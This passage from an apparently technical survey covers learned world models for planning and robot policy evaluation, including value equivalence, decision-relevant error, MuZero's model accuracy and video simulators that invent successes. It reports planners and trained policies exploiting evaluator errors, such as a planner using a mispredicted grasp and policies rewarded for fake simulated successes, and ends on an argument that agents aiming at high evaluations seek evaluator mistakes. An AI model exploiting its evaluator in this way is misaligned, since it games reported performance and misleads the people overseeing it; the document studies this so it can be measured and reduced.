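Another remedy is to collect new recordings of the planner's behaviour. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a fixed world model fails most often in states that only the updated policy visits. World-VLA-Loop, one of the systems in that survey, therefore runs the updated policy and trains the world model on the results.

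In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a neural network to improve plans step by step, using a world model that stayed fixed. In a task where an arm moves a cube, the planner exploited an error in how the model predicted grasping. When the gripper missed the cube, the model still predicted that the cube would move with the arm. The planner already limited its actions to a range taken from the demonstrations, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent the exploit. Retraining the model on the planner's failures recovered much of the lost performance.

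The same repair worked best for Bakshi and Bose's reward models. It requires running a flawed planner in the real world, at least for a while.

### Keeping proposals near the data

A planner can also avoid the model's weak spots by never proposing unusual motions. Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, built such a planner to rescue robot policies that get stuck. A learned value function monitors the policy and triggers the planner when progress stalls. The planner then works as follows:

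1. It asks the policy for its next ten actions.
2. It creates variations on them by adding random changes. These follow the patterns in which recorded actions vary together, and 13 patterns account for 98% of the variation in what would otherwise be 60 separate numbers.
3. A small world model predicts where each variation leads, and the value function scores the predictions.
4. The planner draws new variations around the best ones, repeats this a few times, executes the first few actions of the winner and hands control back to the policy.

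In 3,000 simulated trials on ten household tasks, this raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. A real robot arm opened a lunchbox in 40% of 120 trials without it and 60% of 50 trials with it. When Crosby and colleagues replaced the recorded patterns with ordinary smooth noise on four of the simulated tasks, average success fell from 80.9% to 76.2%, so staying near the data accounts for a modest part of the gain.

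The planner turned 369 simulated attempts from failures into successes and 102 from successes into failures. Some of the new failures began with a false alarm from the value function, and others came from errors in the world model. In a task that involved putting a wine bottle on top of a cabinet, the model predicted grasps on the thin bottle that didn't happen, and the arm sometimes knocked the bottle over. The success rate on that task fell by one percentage point. As Crosby and colleagues write, their proposals reduce exploitation without eliminating it.

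### Learning Minecraft inside a model

Among these studies, the most impressive success of training inside a learned model is Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). Its task was to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. This takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play and never played the real game during training.

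Hafner and colleagues first trained a world model to predict the video from the actions. They then trained a policy to copy the recorded players, along with a reward model that recognised when a player had completed a step such as crafting a tool. Finally, they improved the policy by reinforcement learning on predicted video alone. Over 1,000 hour-long games, the agent made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time, and found a diamond in 0.7%. A large pretrained vision-language model trained to copy the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Reinforcement learning inside the world model also helped the agent reach each step faster.

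Several features of the training limit exploitation:

- Each simulated attempt starts from a recorded moment of play.
- A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the one that copied human players.
- Training uses only whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, and ignores by how much. A hugely overrated outcome therefore counts no more than a slightly overrated one.
- The world model learns from an unselected sample of the recordings. Training it mostly on successful play would have made its predictions too optimistic.
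- A little noise in the model's memory of past frames makes it less sensitive to its own small mistakes.

The world model was also much better than earlier ones. Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and 14 succeeded. Only five succeeded in the best earlier model, which tended to fill the scene with large structures after the player had placed a few blocks.

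The model was still far from exact. Objects in the inventory sometimes changed for no reason, and its memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds. The agent's discount factor of 0.997 gives it an effective horizon of 333 steps, or about 17 seconds of play. To rule out reversals larger than a tenth of the maximum return at that horizon, the model would have to misplace no more than about one part in 3,000 of the probability, in every state and for every action. A model with such a short memory almost certainly doesn't meet that standard, yet the agent trained inside it obtained iron pickaxes nearly three times as often as the copying agent. Some of the policy's predicted improvement was therefore real, though the success rates don't show how much.

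## Which prediction errors spoil a judgement

A world model can be wrong about many things without misleading a planner, because the planner uses only part of each prediction, and only to compare plans. Dreamer 4's world model sometimes changed the objects in the inventory for no reason, yet training inside it made a policy better at Minecraft.

### What a model may leave out

Suppose a robot can either pull a closed drawer or wait. Pulling opens the drawer 80% of the time, and an open drawer earns a reward of 1. A faulty lamp is on or off at random at each step. Suppose also that a world model predicts the drawer correctly but predicts that the lamp never changes. It then assigns half of the probability to the wrong next states. For an error that large, the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is 2.4 steps. Yet the model values every plan correctly at any horizon, because the reward doesn't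 depend on the lamp.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Planners that work with value functions repeat one kind of update. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, it is

$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

where the policy chooses the action $a$ and the model supplies the next state $s'$. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this update gives the same result in both, for every policy and function in the sets and every state. If the drawer is closed and the policy pulls, the update is $\gamma\,[0.8\,v(\text{open}) + 0.2\,v(\text{closed})]$ with or without the mistake about the lamp, as long as $v$ ignores the lamp.

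This leaves a lot of freedom. The example has four states and two actions, and for each of the eight pairs of state and action a model needs three probabilities (the fourth follows from them), or 24 in all. Value equivalence for all policies and all functions of the drawer fixes one probability per pair, the chance that the drawer will be open. The other 16 can take any values. In general, the number left free is at most

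$$|S|\,\left(|S||A| - mk\right)$$

for $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions. Here "always pull" and "always wait" cover all policies, because every other policy mixes them, and two functions cover everything that depends only on the drawer. With enough policies and functions, only the true model remains.

The choice of functions matters when the evaluator is a trained network. If the network scores bright images too highly, $v$ depends on the lamp and the two models are no longer equivalent. The details a world model can safely ignore therefore depend on the evaluator's biases as well as on the task.

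Developers usually train a world model to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible. A small model may use its limited capacity on the lamp. Grimm and colleagues proved that this training can fail to produce a value-equivalent model even when the model is flexible enough to be one. In small tasks, such as catching a falling ball, they trained models on the value updates instead. These models led to better policies, and in two of the tasks the advantage was greatest when the models had the least capacity.

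### The same amount of error in different places

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) moved a model's errors between relevant and irrelevant variables while keeping the total nearly constant. Their agent moves around an eight-by-eight grid divided in two by a wall. It has to pick up a key, open a door in the wall and reach a goal within 60 steps. Six numbers represent the relevant variables: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. Six more represent the irrelevant ones: a colour that stays fixed during each attempt, a switch that flips at every step, and the positions of two wandering objects.

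In the main runs, the planner simulates every sequence of four moves and scores the results with the exact optimal value function, which uses only the six relevant numbers. The world model is therefore the only source of error. Of the 55 world models, 48 are the true rules plus random noise, with separate noise levels for the relevant and irrelevant numbers. The other seven are trained neural networks.

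| Where the noise falls | Total error | Error on relevant numbers | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant numbers only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant numbers only, much stronger | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| Mostly relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |

(Even the true rules have some error, because one of the wandering objects jumps at random.) The third column is the decision-relevant prediction error, which averages the squared error over $H$ predicted steps:

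$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\left(\hat s_{t,j} - s_{t,j}\right)^2\right]$$

The weight $w_j$ depends on how much the optimal value changes when only number $j$ changes. The agent's horizontal position has a weight of 0.29, the door 0.10 and the distractions zero. Across all 55 models, the weighted error had a rank correlation of −0.84 with success, compared with −0.25 for total error. In a smaller set of models, giving the six relevant numbers equal weights worked just as well.

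The experiment's design guarantees part of this result, since a planner that ignores the distractions can't be misled by errors in predicting them. Neither measure was useful for comparing the seven trained networks. Both had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so networks with larger errors tended to do slightly better.

With the noisy models, the planner tolerated small relevant errors because it rounds positions to whole cells. Noise of 0.10 cells per step did no harm, but success fell to 85% at 0.20 and to 37% at 0.35. Noise accumulates during a simulation. At 0.35 cells per step, a coordinate ends up in the wrong cell about 15% of the time after one step and nearly half the time after four. Searching deeper therefore made relevant noise more harmful, while irrelevant noise did no harm at any depth.

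Which errors matter also depends on the task. Wang, Fan and Huang compared a model with noise on the colour and one with noise on the switch. Both succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In a second task, the colour determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. The model with noise on the switch still succeeded 97% of the time, but the model with noise on the colour succeeded only 82% of the time, although its total error was slightly lower.

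An average error can also hide a mistake about a rare but decisive event. One network learned from 12,000 random moves, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. Its total error matched that of noisy models that succeed 97% of the time. But when the agent picked up the key, the network predicted 0.19 for the variable that records whether the agent is carrying it, and the door opens only above 0.5. Every plan that led through the door therefore appeared to fail, and the agent never reached the goal. Another network, trained on the relevant numbers alone, had the lowest decision-relevant error of the trained networks but succeeded only 4% of the time, because its simulations drifted into states unlike its training data.

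The weights came from the exact value function, which developers don't have for a real task. When Wang, Fan and Huang estimated the weights with a learned model, about 40% of the total weight went to distractions, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error did. Even a nearly correct list of relevant variables can fail. Adding the colour to the list for the original task weakened the correlation among the noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45.

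### Errors that all plans share

Planners that work from camera images often compress each image into a list of numbers, called a latent vector. They score a plan by the squared distance between the vector it is predicted to reach and the vector of a goal image. Let $r_k$ be the error in the predicted vector $\hat z_k$ of plan $k$. It consists of the average error over all $K$ candidate plans, $\bar r$, and a remainder $\delta_k$ specific to the plan. The average squared error is then

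$$\frac1K\sum_k |r_k|^2 = |\bar r|^2 + \frac1K\sum_k|\delta_k|^2$$

The shared error counts in full here, but changes the difference between the scores of plans $k$ and $l$ by only $2\,\bar r\cdot(\hat z_k - \hat z_l)$. For example, a model that predicts every image slightly too dark makes a large shared error, but this hardly affects which plan seems to bring the gripper closest to the handle.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) compares the shared and plan-specific parts of prediction error in four families of models on four simulated tasks. Min, Li and colleagues ran 300 candidate plans from each of 256 starting positions, so they knew the true outcomes. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the plan-specific part gave better rankings and better top plans than correcting only the shared part, even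 though it left more total error. But in a separate test with another model, LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part helped more on two tasks.

More training can therefore improve a model's predictions without improving the choice of plan. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) took six pairs of model and task, trained the model in each pair further in three different ways, and tested every version on the same sets of 128 plans. Prediction error fell in all 18 cases, but the choice of plan improved significantly in only seven. In two cases error fell by 23%, but the choice of plan improved in only one of them, closing half the gap to choosing with perfect predictions.

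To explain the difference, Lu and colleagues measured the error that remains after the best possible rescaling of the predicted costs. This remaining error, as a share of the spread in true costs, is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and true costs. The same factor appears in Bakshi and Bose's rule for how hard to search. Reductions in the remaining error had a rank correlation of 0.82 with improvements in the choice of plan, compared with 0.61 for reductions in prediction error.

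Averaging over several models helps, as it does with evaluators. Lu and colleagues trained three copies of a model separately and combined their scores, with a penalty for disagreement. This raised the success rate at pushing a block from 89.6% to 92.0%. With a single copy and three times as many candidates, the success rate was 89.3%.

One-step prediction accuracy does not reliably predict how well a model will support longer plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of LeWorldModel at two planning horizons. At the longer horizon, planning with either of the two versions that had the most accurate one-step predictions did worse than taking random actions. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) found that similar one-step errors can accompany very different losses from choosing the wrong five-step plan.

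### Policies the model has not seen

Value equivalence holds only for a given set of policies, but a planner looks for better, untried ones. This is a problem even for MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess, shogi and many Atari games. MuZero's world model turns the current board or screen into a latent vector, updates the vector for each simulated move, and predicts rewards, values and MuZero's own choice of move. It doesn't predict the next board or screen. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up to the work by Grimm and colleagues, gave this approach some theoretical support by showing that a simplified form of MuZero's training loss limits how far the model's values for policies can be from the true ones.

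He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, checked how close the trained model comes in practice. They trained 20 or 30 MuZero agents on each of three games: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. These versions of the games involve no chance, so a sequence of actions from a given state always earns the same rewards. They ran each sequence in both the game and the model, and compared the discounted totals:

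$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_k - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_k\right|$$

For MuZero's own behaviour, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew with the number of steps $h$. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected its training data.

They then tested every possible sequence of four actions (eight in the pole game) and sorted the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them. The less likely the sequence, the larger the model's error. In the pole and landing games, models from early in training were also inaccurate on the better policies that the same agents learned later. A planner can't discover a better policy by searching longer if the model gives that policy a bad score.

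To measure the effect on planning, He and colleagues took MuZero's value network out of the search and used simulated play in the model instead. At each step, the search tries the action $a$ with the highest

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the estimated value so far, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action, and $N$ is the total number of tries. $P(a)$ is the policy prior, a network's estimate of how likely MuZero is to choose the action, and $c$ sets how much the second term counts. If the search has tried two actions equally often, one with a prior of 50% gets fifty times the bonus of one with a prior of 1%.

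Setting $P(a)$ equal for all actions lets the search explore freely. With the learned model, free search failed completely in the landing game and Breakout, and worked only partly for the pole. When the prior guided the search, planning with the learned model improved on the prior alone in the pole and landing games, but by much less than planning with the true rules did. In Breakout, planning with the learned model brought no improvement.

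In the pole game, He and colleagues also measured the model's errors along the paths the search simulated. The errors were smaller when the search used the prior than when it used equal probabilities, and the search stayed closer to the prior in KL divergence. The prior therefore works much like Dreamer 4's KL penalty, keeping optimisation near behaviour the model has learned from.

These are simple games, and removing the value network puts MuZero at a disadvantage. The complete program played much better with search than without it. The evidence suggests that MuZero's model is good enough to improve on familiar behaviour, but unreliable for evaluating very different behaviour.

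### What the chosen plans really do

A model trained on demonstrations learns only from the actions the demonstrator chose, but a planner also has to judge the alternatives. *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) trained two versions of a small model for a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. One version learned only from human demonstrations. The other also learned from about 6,000 short variations, in which a simulator computed the results of slightly changing the demonstrator's actions.

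Both versions chose from the same 256 twelve-step plans in each of 1,911 states. A fixed geometric formula scored each plan from its predicted positions, so any error in the score came from the predictions. Pandya ran every plan in the simulator to find its true score. With the extra variations, the rank correlation between predicted and true scores rose from 0.49 to 0.80. The chosen plan's true score was on average 2.77 units worse than the best plan's, down from 7.56, where a unit is roughly one pixel.

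Yet in complete attempts, the better version predicted that its chosen plans would make 10.9 pixels of progress, but they made only 1.2. We would expect such a gap from the optimizer's curse. The cost also falls when the agent approaches the block, so a plan can score well without moving the block.

Pandya also tested whether proposing plans or judging them was the bottleneck. When the simulator scored the plans instead of the learned model, with the generator's proposals unchanged, the block covered 12.2 percentage points more of the target. Giving the generator exact simulated states while the learned model still scored the plans made no detectable difference. Judging was therefore the bottleneck in this test, and the errors came from the world model rather than the cost formula.

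A roughly accurate model can rank plans fairly well and still add little to a good plan generator. The extra variations improved judging and raised the planner's coverage of the target from 43.8% to 78.4%, but a policy that only copied the demonstrations reached 78.3%. The planner fully covered the target more often, but tuning the copying policy removed that advantage. In a door-opening task, more varied data raised the planner's success rate from 78.6% to 88.2%, while a copying policy succeeded 98.6% of the time.

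### Benchmarks that score decisions

Many benchmarks for robot world models mainly measure how good the predicted video looks. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this with how useful the models are. It combines 16 measures of video quality into one score for each of 14 models. The score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings, but at only 0.360 with success at planning a simulated robot's actions. The planning correlation is very uncertain because the paper reports planning results for only six models on two tasks. None of the six succeeded more than 35% of the time on either task, compared with 77% and 66% for an ordinary robot policy.

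Reka's *WorldModelGym*, which the AI company launched in 2026, tests choices directly. It freezes a game or robot simulation and offers the world model five sequences of actions, one of them random, whose true rewards Reka has already measured. The model predicts the total reward of each sequence, and the benchmark selects the one with the highest prediction. The result is a normalised regret:

$$\frac{\text{best reward} - \text{reward of the chosen sequence}}{\text{best reward} - \text{reward of the random sequence}}$$

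In one example, a robot arm has to press a button, and the five sequences earn rewards of 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33. A model that picks the second-best sequence has a regret of $(620-272)/(620-33) = 0.59$. The benchmark also reports how far the predicted rewards are from the true ones, since a model can choose correctly by luck.

With only five options to choose from, a low regret on this test doesn't show that a model can withstand strong search.

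In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that no single score can rank world models for every purpose, because accuracy is well defined only for a stated set of policies and values. For models meant for planning or training policies, they recommend measuring exploitability as well. In their survey, they found that recent work on video-generating world models rarely reports it.

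## Testing policies inside learned simulators

Testing a robot policy on real hardware is slow. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, give the example of OpenVLA, a general-purpose policy that took 100 hours of human work to test in 2,500 trials. A world model that generates video offers a cheaper test, because the policy can act on generated camera images instead of real ones. For the drawer, it works as follows:

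1. The test starts from a real photograph of the closed drawer and the instruction to open it.
2. The policy receives both and outputs a short series of motor commands.
3. The video model generates what the camera would show while the arm carries out those commands.
4. The policy receives the last generated image and outputs its next commands. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the time runs out.
5. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, receives a few frames of the finished video and judges whether the robot did what the instruction asked.

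The policy's estimated success rate is the share of videos that the judge accepts. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) described an early version of this procedure, now called WorldGym, in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*. They argue that one video model could in principle test every policy on every task, because all robots obey the same physical laws.

### Checking the simulator and the judge

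The estimate depends on two trained models, and either can be wrong. To check the video model, developers give it the commands from a recorded attempt and compare the generated video with the recording. Quevedo and colleagues measured the difference in pixels, over the whole image and over the robot arm alone. Such measures are only a rough guide, since three of them correlated at about 0.4 with people's verdicts on whether a generated video matched the original.

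To check the judge, developers show it videos of attempts whose outcomes they know. WorldGym's judge, GPT-4o, recognised 95% of the successes in videos from LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator, and accepted none of the failures. It recognised 81% of the successes in videos of a real robot. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) tested a newer judge, Claude Opus 5.5, on 48 real attempts. It recognised all 24 successes but also accepted six of the 24 failures.

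These checks use real videos, and a judge that is reliable on those may not be reliable on the generated videos it has to assess. In some of WorldGym's videos, an orange disappears or one object turns into another, which never happens in a recording.

A little algebra shows how the two kinds of error combine. Suppose the video shows a success for a share $u$ of the attempts that would really succeed and for a share $v$ of those that would really fail. The judge accepts videos that show a success at rate $a$ and the others at rate $b$. A policy with a true success rate of $s$ then gets the estimate

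$$\hat s = B + (A-B)\,s, \qquad A = ua + (1-u)b, \qquad B = va + (1-v)b$$

With $u = 0.9$, $v = 0.2$, $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.05$, this is $\hat s = 0.23 + 0.63\,s$. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time gets an estimate of 61%, but one that succeeds 10% of the time gets 29%. The better policy still ranks first if the four rates are the same for both policies.

### Measuring agreement

Studies compare the estimates $\hat s_i$ with the real success rates $s_i$ of $K$ policies in three main ways. The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs lie to a rising straight line. In the example above it would be exactly 1, even though the estimate for the weak policy is almost three times too high. The mean absolute error is the average of $|\hat s_i - s_i|$, so it does reflect that mistake.

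The third measure, the mean maximum rank violation, concerns the order of the policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j\ne i}\; |s_i - s_j|\;\mathbf 1\!\left[(\hat s_i > \hat s_j) \ne (s_i > s_j)\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest gap in real success rates among the wrongly ordered pairs that include it, then averages these gaps over all policies. If three policies really succeed 20%, 50% and 60% of the time and the simulator swaps the order of the last two, the result is $(0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 \approx 0.07$.

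The correlation between simulated and real success rates also depends on how much the policies' real success rates vary. Suppose the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation will be about 0.98. If their standard deviation is only 5 points, as it might be for successive versions of one policy, the correlation will be about 0.71 with the same simulator.

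### Six policies, eight checkpoints

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the highest correlation between estimated and real success rates, 0.983, in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*. They took six general-purpose policies that had each attempted the same 90 real-world sessions, generated a video of each of the 540 attempts and had GPT-5 judge the videos. The mean absolute error was 2.4 percentage points. The rank violation was only 0.002 and came from a single pair of policies, which had equal estimates although one had one more real success than the other.

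The 540 attempts make each success rate more precise, but the correlation is still based on only six points. If the policies were a random sample from a larger population, a standard 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.84 to nearly 1. The test also left out step 4. The video model received the commands that each policy had issued in the session, so no policy had to react to a generated image. In a full test, a small mistake in one image can change the next command and everything after it.

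Google DeepMind's robotics team tested eight saved versions, or checkpoints, of its Gemini Robotics policies in a simulator built on the company's Veo video model. The 2025 report, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, compares the results with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot on five tasks. The simulator predicted which checkpoints would do better, both in familiar scenes and in scenes where the team had edited the starting images to include new objects or backgrounds. It also helped the team find unsafe behaviour without risking an accident. The checkpoints all come from one family, so they vary less than separately designed policies would, and the result may not carry over to other robots' policies.

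Ma and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of simulators. Their benchmark pairs real and generated attempts at eight tasks, some involving soft objects, and the policies do react to the generated images. They collected 324,000 generated video segments from the entries of more than 100 teams in a public competition. A complete attempt takes 20 to 30 segments, so this is about 11,000 to 16,000 attempts. The real attempts came from people operating the robot and from checkpoints of a single policy, GigaBrain, so this study also covers many more simulators than policies.

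Three people scored the simulated video of each complete attempt from 0 to 3. A video got at least 2 if it ended with the same outcome as the real attempt and at most 1 if it didn't, however realistic it looked. The simulators that kept following the robot's commands over a long attempt did better than those with the most realistic frames. Ma and colleagues used these findings to build a model that beat strong competitors by 14.9% on the main measure of agreement.

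### Successes that never happened

WorldGym's own results already contained a warning. Quevedo and colleagues tested OpenVLA in their video model and in LIBERO, which supplied the true success rates. They also tested three worse versions of the policy, which they made by adding random noise to its commands:

| Policy | Success rate in LIBERO | Estimate from the video model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average of four groups of tasks | 67% | 42% |
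| With a little noise | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise | 6% | 28% |
| With a lot of noise | 0% | 12% |

They point out that the estimates ranked the three noisy versions correctly. But the estimate for the least noisy version was higher than the average for the original policy, although the original was really about seven times as successful. This reversal may be due to chance, since the standard error of the 50% figure is 15 points. Even so, the video model's estimates didn't reflect an almost complete collapse in performance. The model had trained partly on OpenVLA's own attempts, but noisy commands were unfamiliar to it, and Quevedo and colleagues conclude that such commands make it more likely to show successes that wouldn't happen.

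Two studies from late 2026 found the same bias in newer simulators. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, generated videos of 240 attempts by four policies at three two-handed tasks, each in an easy and a hard setting. People judged the videos, which removes the automatic judge as a source of error, and a conventional simulator supplied the true outcomes. In the comparison model's videos, robots often completed a task after a failed grasp. The best-fitting line was

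$$\hat s = 0.087 + 0.919\,s$$

so a policy that never succeeded would get an estimate of about 9%, while a policy that always succeeded would get about the right one. The mean absolute error was 12.9 percentage points.

*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested several checkpoints of one policy in closed loop, with the policy reacting to the generated images. Two existing video models overestimated success, especially for the weaker checkpoints, which made the weak and strong checkpoints look more alike than they were.

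The likely cause is the training data. Collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a video model has few examples of a gripper rising without an object and learns that objects rise when grippers rise. The pixels that show whether the fingers are touching an object also make up a tiny part of each image, so ordinary training gives them little weight.

The two groups repaired this in different ways. Li and colleagues altered the commands of recorded attempts so that some grasps would miss, generated videos of the results, and used reinforcement learning to make implausible videos rarer. Because there were no real recordings of the altered attempts to compare with, they scored the videos with a reward model trained on people's labels for tens of thousands of generated videos. People saw an implausible interaction in 48% of 160 altered attempts before the repair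 and 6% after it. In the test of the four policies, the repaired model's error was 7.1 points.

The reward model is a third learned evaluator, and it too can be wrong. On unseen videos, it agreed with people about implausible interactions 83% of the time. Li and colleagues warn that when something blocks the camera's view, the model may reward a video that looks right but shows the wrong outcome.

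Liu and colleagues instead added the policy's own attempts, including failed ones, to the training data. They also trained a critic to tell generated videos from recordings of the same commands, and trained the video model to make the two harder to tell apart. The critic assesses several seconds at once, because whether a grasp held often becomes clear only when the arm lifts. The chance that a failed attempt scored higher than a successful one fell from 29% to 15%, and the estimates for weak checkpoints became more accurate.

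### A ranking that reversed

A simulator's errors can change the ranking of policies only if they affect some policies differently from others. Scardecchia and Yang ran three policies (OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X) on 17 tasks inside several video models and compared the estimated success rates with published rates from a real robot. These models start each frame as random noise and remove it over a series of sampling steps, and using fewer steps makes the simulation faster but cruder.

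With ten steps, a standard model's estimates correlated at 0.51 with the real rates across all 51 policy-task pairs. With two steps, the correlation fell to 0.21, and the simulator ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order. Two other models of this kind failed in the same way.

The breakdown would have been easy to miss. Within each policy, the simulator distinguished easy tasks from hard ones about as well with two steps as with ten. Only the comparison between policies broke down. In the formula above, $A$ and $B$ had shifted by different amounts for different policies. A developer who had checked the simulator on Octo alone would have seen a correlation of 0.57 instead of 0.58 and concluded that the faster setting was safe.

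Training the standard kind of model for twice as long didn't help. It helped to change how the model compresses images, so that each compressed image became easier to predict from the previous one. Two models of this kind ranked the three policies in their real order with two sampling steps and had correlations of 0.51 and 0.67. However, each model was trained only once, and a random guess would put three policies in the right order one time in six.

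### Policies trained against the simulator

All these tests used policies trained elsewhere, so the policies' mistakes were unrelated to the simulator's. Training a policy inside the simulator can link the two, because the policy gets a reward whenever the judge accepts the generated video, whether or not the success is real.

Suppose that 50% of a policy's attempts really succeed and another 5% fail but look like successes in the simulator. The simulator then estimates a success rate of 55%, which is close enough for most purposes. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every rewarded attempt by the same factor, so the ratio of real to false successes stays at ten to one. As the penalty weakens, the simulated success rate approaches 100% and the real rate approaches 91%.

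Weak policies, which most need training, fare much worse. For OpenVLA with a little noise, the real success rate was 9% and the estimate 50%, so at most about a fifth of the simulated successes can have been real. If training reinforced them all equally, the simulated rate would again approach 100%, but the real rate would stay below 20%.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that training reinforces real and invented successes equally. If the simulated drawer opens whenever the gripper passes near the handle, a sloppy motion is easier to learn than a precise grasp. Training can also produce motions that none of the six tested policies made, and the theorem on reversed rankings discussed earlier implies that almost any imperfect model misranks some policies. Agreement on those six is therefore weak evidence that the simulator will rank newly trained policies correctly.

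### Language models that predict web pages

Agents that use websites must also choose between trying an action and predicting its result. A click can buy something or delete a file, and many sites have no way to undo it. In 2024, Yu Gu and colleagues built WebDreamer, which uses a language model to describe what the page would show after each of several possible actions. The model then scores how much closer each predicted page would bring the agent to its goal, and the agent takes the action with the highest score.

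On VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites, simulation raised the agent's success rate from 17.6% to 23.6%. A tree search that actually visited the pages did somewhat better, but it had to backtrack, which real websites often don't allow.

Hyungjoo Chae and colleagues published a similar method at about the same time. They had found that ordinary language models were little better than chance at recognising which page would follow an action. So they trained a small model to describe only what an action changes, since most of a web page stays the same. With this model, an agent based on GPT-4o completed 16.6% of the tasks on a similar benchmark, WebArena, compared with 12.8% without simulation. WebEvolver (2025) uses a learned model of web pages both to help the agent choose actions and to generate training material for it, and reports a gain of about 10% over other agents that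 train on their own attempts.

These agents were weak by the standards of late 2026. They failed most of their tasks, and their gains of four to six points may not carry over to agents that usually succeed. The simulators can also be biased in the same direction as the video models, as the unfounded assurances of success in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) showed.

Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues for going further and training agents mostly inside learned simulators wherever real actions are slow, expensive or dangerous. For instance, an agent practising in someone's live account could move their money. The agent would still act in the real world occasionally, and the results would be used to correct both the simulator and the agent.

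### From ranking policies to improving them

Liu and colleagues treat evaluation and optimisation as separate demands on a simulator, which can meet the first without meeting the second. Evaluation requires estimates that reflect the differences between existing policies, while optimisation requires that the behaviour the simulator rewards also works when the improved policy runs on a real robot.

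The model that Tu and colleagues built ranked six policies well, with a correlation of 0.983, but helped only slightly in choosing a policy's next move. For the second test, they adapted the model to LIBERO. At each decision, the policy proposed four short motions, the model generated a video of each, and the reward model Robometer picked the best. Success on 90 tasks rose from 27.8% to 30.0%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different tasks and different evaluators. But choosing among four motions is also harder than ranking six policies. The motions come from the same policy in the same situation and may differ by a centimetre, whereas a policy's success rate averages over 90 attempts, in which many of the simulator's mistakes cancel out.

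Training inside a learned simulator can nevertheless work well. Liu and colleagues first trained a policy on a few demonstrations, then improved it by reinforcement learning on generated video. Its average success rate on LIBERO tasks rose from 53.3% to 90.0%, close to what training in LIBERO itself achieved. They also tested four tasks, including stacking cups and inserting a test tube, on a real two-armed robot, with 50 trials per task. Training in the repaired simulator raised success by 20 percentage points on average. Training in the unrepaired simulator, the kind that overestimated weak checkpoints, raised it by 8 points, so a biased simulator can still be useful for training.

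The repaired simulator had learned from recordings of a policy's successes and failures, including the mistakes that policy training would have to correct. The simulator then stayed fixed while the policy changed. Liu and colleagues suggest updating the simulator and the policy alternately, much as World-VLA-Loop does.

A developer can tell when the simulator needs an update by running the policy on the real robot at several points during training and comparing its real and simulated success rates. If the simulated rate keeps rising while the real one stalls, the policy has begun to exploit the simulator. A correlation between simulated and real success measured before training can't reveal this, because none of the policies used to compute it had learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

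## Should an agent aim at high plan evaluations?

Developers can retrain an evaluator on its failures, audit it, or keep a planner's proposals close to the data. In late 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued, partly in work with Garrett Baker, that these fixes leave a bad design in place. If an agent aims to find plans that an evaluator rates highly, an overrated plan serves that aim just as well as a good one, so the agent has a reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes.

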